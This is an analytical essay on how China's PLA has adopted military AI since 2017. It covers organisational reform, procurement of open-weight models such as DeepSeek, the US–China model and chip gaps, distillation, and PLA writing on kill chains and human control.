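Of the four changes Liu predicted, the change in organisation is the easiest to see. In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had been the core of its information warfare since 2016, and put separate aerospace, cyberspace and information support forces directly under the CMC. The US Department of War says the change was meant to improve information networks and joint operations, so it is part of informatization. The new Information Support Force runs the networks that military AI would need, but there is no sign that AI prompted the reform.

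The evidence on equipment is thinner. By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites able to gather intelligence, 67 of them launched that year. The Department of War lists automated detection and tracking from low orbit among the technologies the PLA is "investing in and fielding". This is the same sorting task as the coastal search for missile launchers, done from space. Of everything in the Department's account, it comes closest to AI in service. But "investing in and fielding" covers both research and finished systems, and the Department gives no figures for how well the software works. The PLA has also tried to apply lessons about autonomous platforms from the war in Ukraine to its units and training.

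So far, the main change in how the PLA fights has been in its doctrine. Since 2021, PLA texts have described "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare" as the core operational concept. Sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space would feed one network, AI would search the data for weak points in the American system, and commanders would strike those points with whatever force was best placed. Kania traced this aim back to the "trump card" weapons of the 1990s. The PLA practised joint command in two large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, but the Department of War mentions no AI in its account of them. It does think the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its war games.

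The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets at the Beijing parade of September 2025. A parade shows that a machine exists, but not how many the troops have or how well its software works. Two Chinese companies also flew prototypes of a new generation of fighter in December 2024. These fighters may one day guide uncrewed aircraft, but the Department of War expects them in service only by 2035.

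Contract awards are better evidence than parades, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading suppliers, much as Kania had found in 2017. The 1,222 organisations with a single award suggest that the PLA is also trying out many other suppliers, but a single small contract falls well short of the shared construction that Liu called for.

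Requests for proposals show what the PLA wants before anyone has agreed to build it. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* covers thousands of them from the same two years and finds that the PLA sought AI in every domain of war. More recent notices name commercial products. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which draws on a US congressional investigation, the PLA asked in October 2024 for models from the company Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attacks, and requested a model to help write medical records.

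These notices support Liu's advice on sharing more than his forecast of revolution. The models are "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the numbers a model has learned, so anyone can download it and run it on a network with no internet connection. The PLA can therefore use a civilian product without a joint laboratory or even the company's cooperation. But the investigators did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and using it to write medical records would not change how an army fights.

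### The gap in models

Chinese AI has come much closer to the American frontier since Liu spoke. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, reports that the gap has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, put it about eight months behind. But a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the gap at four months for open-weight models.

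Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. That figure can be accurate even if Chinese models lag by many months. If the best American model scores 97 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 94, the gap is only three points, but an American model may have passed 94 six months earlier. As both approach full marks, the difference in scores shrinks even if the delay stays the same.

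Models with similar general scores can also differ greatly in the skills that matter to a military. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. When the American and British governments tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

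But in September, two months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that the US could no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. The committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and a model that matches an American one from the spring may not match the newest. Still, whether a model can break into the target matters more to an attacker than how it ranks.

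Some of this progress comes from "distillation", in which developers train one model on another's answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had also used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

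Distillation can help a follower stay close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the copy depends on what the leader has already built and the leader can try to cut off access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

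### Chips and export controls

The gap in chips is harder to measure in months because it depends on the chips' speed and memory, the software written for them and how many a factory can make. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules repeatedly. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), a market study from June, describes "unprecedented pressure" on Chinese chip makers but also an opportunity for them to replace foreign suppliers. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China wants to make the whole chain itself, from chips to applications.

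The controls did not quickly cut off the PLA's supply of chips. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) used procurement records to track purchases by organisations tied to the PLA and found no significant fall in the number of AI chips bought after the 2022 rules. However, a count of chips can miss a drop in quality, and the study came out before the later rounds of controls.

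Export controls may also affect the PLA less than the civilian companies, because training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, while running a finished one for a command post takes a few servers. The controls would then affect the PLA mainly by slowing the companies whose models it wants to download. Those companies responded to the chip shortage by concentrating on cheap, "good enough" open models, in DW's description, and such models suit an isolated military network well. The controls have probably held back China's best models while encouraging the kind its army can most easily use.

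### The gap in military use

The United States has also been advancing, which Liu tended to overlook in his argument about overtaking. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to millions of its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reports mixed reviews from the first users. The Pentagon planned to add xAI's Grok models in early 2026 for work with sensitive but unclassified information. The PLA sought comparable tools in notices of January and July 2026, but the notices don't show how many of its personnel have them.

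American forces also used AI in operations during the 2026 war with Iran. Combat tests a system against an enemy who hides and deceives, and it exposes mistakes that an exercise would miss, though use in combat does not prove that the software worked well. The PLA has no equivalent experience. The American lead in military use of AI may therefore have grown in 2026, even as the lead in models stayed small by the standards of 2017.

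### Has the PLA overtaken anyone?

According to the Department of War, the PLA still regards itself as weaker than the U.S. military, and China's leaders remain unsure that it could take Taiwan while holding off American forces. China has moved ahead by one older measure, annual spending on military equipment, according to a Washington consultancy's finding reported in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). That would be overtaking by conventional means, buying more ships, aircraft and missiles, and it owes little to AI.

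Takagi asks whether the PLA expects too much of AI. He read about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed intelligentization. Their authors warned that weapons might escape control, that training data might be biased, and that fighting at machine speed might move too fast for political leaders to keep up. They also recognized that most battlefield data is unlabeled and that an enemy will mix false signals with true ones. Many still put their hopes in AI because they expected it to create new forms of war in which these problems would no longer matter. One compared the problems to the horse manure on London's streets, which stopped being a problem once cars replaced horses.

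Takagi draws a comparison with Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist of the 1920s who believed that bombing alone could make a country surrender. No country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of bombing, and defenders learned to use radar and anti-aircraft guns. But air power changed how every major army fought. The PLA could overestimate AI as badly as Douhet overestimated the bomber and still be right to invest in it. The objection also applies less to Liu's forecast than to the boldest articles of 2023, because he never claimed that AI would win wars by itself.

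In December 2024, Chai and Hsieh in Taiwan took the more measured view that China could not soon reverse its general lag but could gain an advantage in chosen areas. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well, since Zhipu's model came close to the frontier in cyber operations while Kimi K3, a stronger model overall, did not. But their view is hard to test, because a large military will nearly always lead in something. In March 2025, an article in Japan's *CISTEC Journal* described the 2018 picture of Chinese military AI as too rosy. That judgment is fair for fielded systems but less so for civilian models, which improved greatly after the article appeared.

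RAND, an American research organisation, sees the main question as whether the PLA can connect what it has. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA-linked journals and newspapers. Much of this writing is about the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the steps from finding a target to striking it.

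Slow links can delay a strike even when software speeds up the search. Suppose that finding a missile launcher takes 60 minutes, sending the report to a commander 20, and ordering the strike another 20. Software that cuts the search to one minute reduces the total from 100 minutes to 41. Even perfect search software could then save only one more minute. The remaining 40 depend on how well the drone unit, the headquarters and the missile battery share data. Liu's call for unified standards in March 2017 addressed this problem, but it drew far less attention abroad than his talk of revolution.

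The PLA authors whom Wang and colleagues read admit to a shortage of data, weak algorithms and commanders who understand too little about AI. Corruption may make the data worse, and an AI system that learns from false readiness reports will give its commander a false picture more quickly. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the CMC, complained of poor equipment and of false reports to the commission's leaders. He disappeared from public view a year later, and the Department of War believes he was detained.

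Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what happens in units, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the PLA may have solved problems that its researchers still write about. Newer AI models can also write much of the software needed to connect systems, but they can't make rival services share data, which was already difficult before AI.

### How PLA thinking has moved since Liu

Liu considered the combination of human and machine intelligence optimal. Some authors in Takagi's sample instead describe AI's role growing in phases. AI first advises the commander, for example by finding similar wars in history. It then drafts whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the last phase, it runs the process from planning through combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. One argument for expecting this last phase is that AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the American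 bar exam and might soon surpass most commanders. This argument repeats the mistake Jia and Wang found in the writing about AlphaGo.

Others are more cautious. Zhang Long has written about both the capabilities and the limits of military AI, and several authors in Takagi's sample insist that humans will remain decisive. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng have discussed artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Their interest goes further than the government's, if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a practical tool and are not aiming for general intelligence.

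In 2017, Chinese officers feared falling a generation behind foreign rivals, but their ambition has since grown. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote of the PLA creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". At the legislature's annual session on 7 March that year, Xi called for faster development of "new quality combat power", which PLA officers associate with AI and big data. Liu never gave a date, but according to Asia Times's account of an earlier Pentagon report, the PLA expected to field a range of "algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030.

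The two surveys of PLA writing disagree about how much it discusses the risks. Takagi found frequent warnings about escalation and loss of control in newspaper articles from 2023, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to either in the literature of 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that they read different kinds of texts. Takagi read essays on military theory, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on academic journals, where an engineer improving a kill chain has less reason to discuss how a war might escalate.

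In March 2026, China's defence ministry declared that humans must stay in charge of military AI. China had already affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The ministry's principle, like Liu's idea of hybrid intelligence, does not specify which decisions a machine may make.
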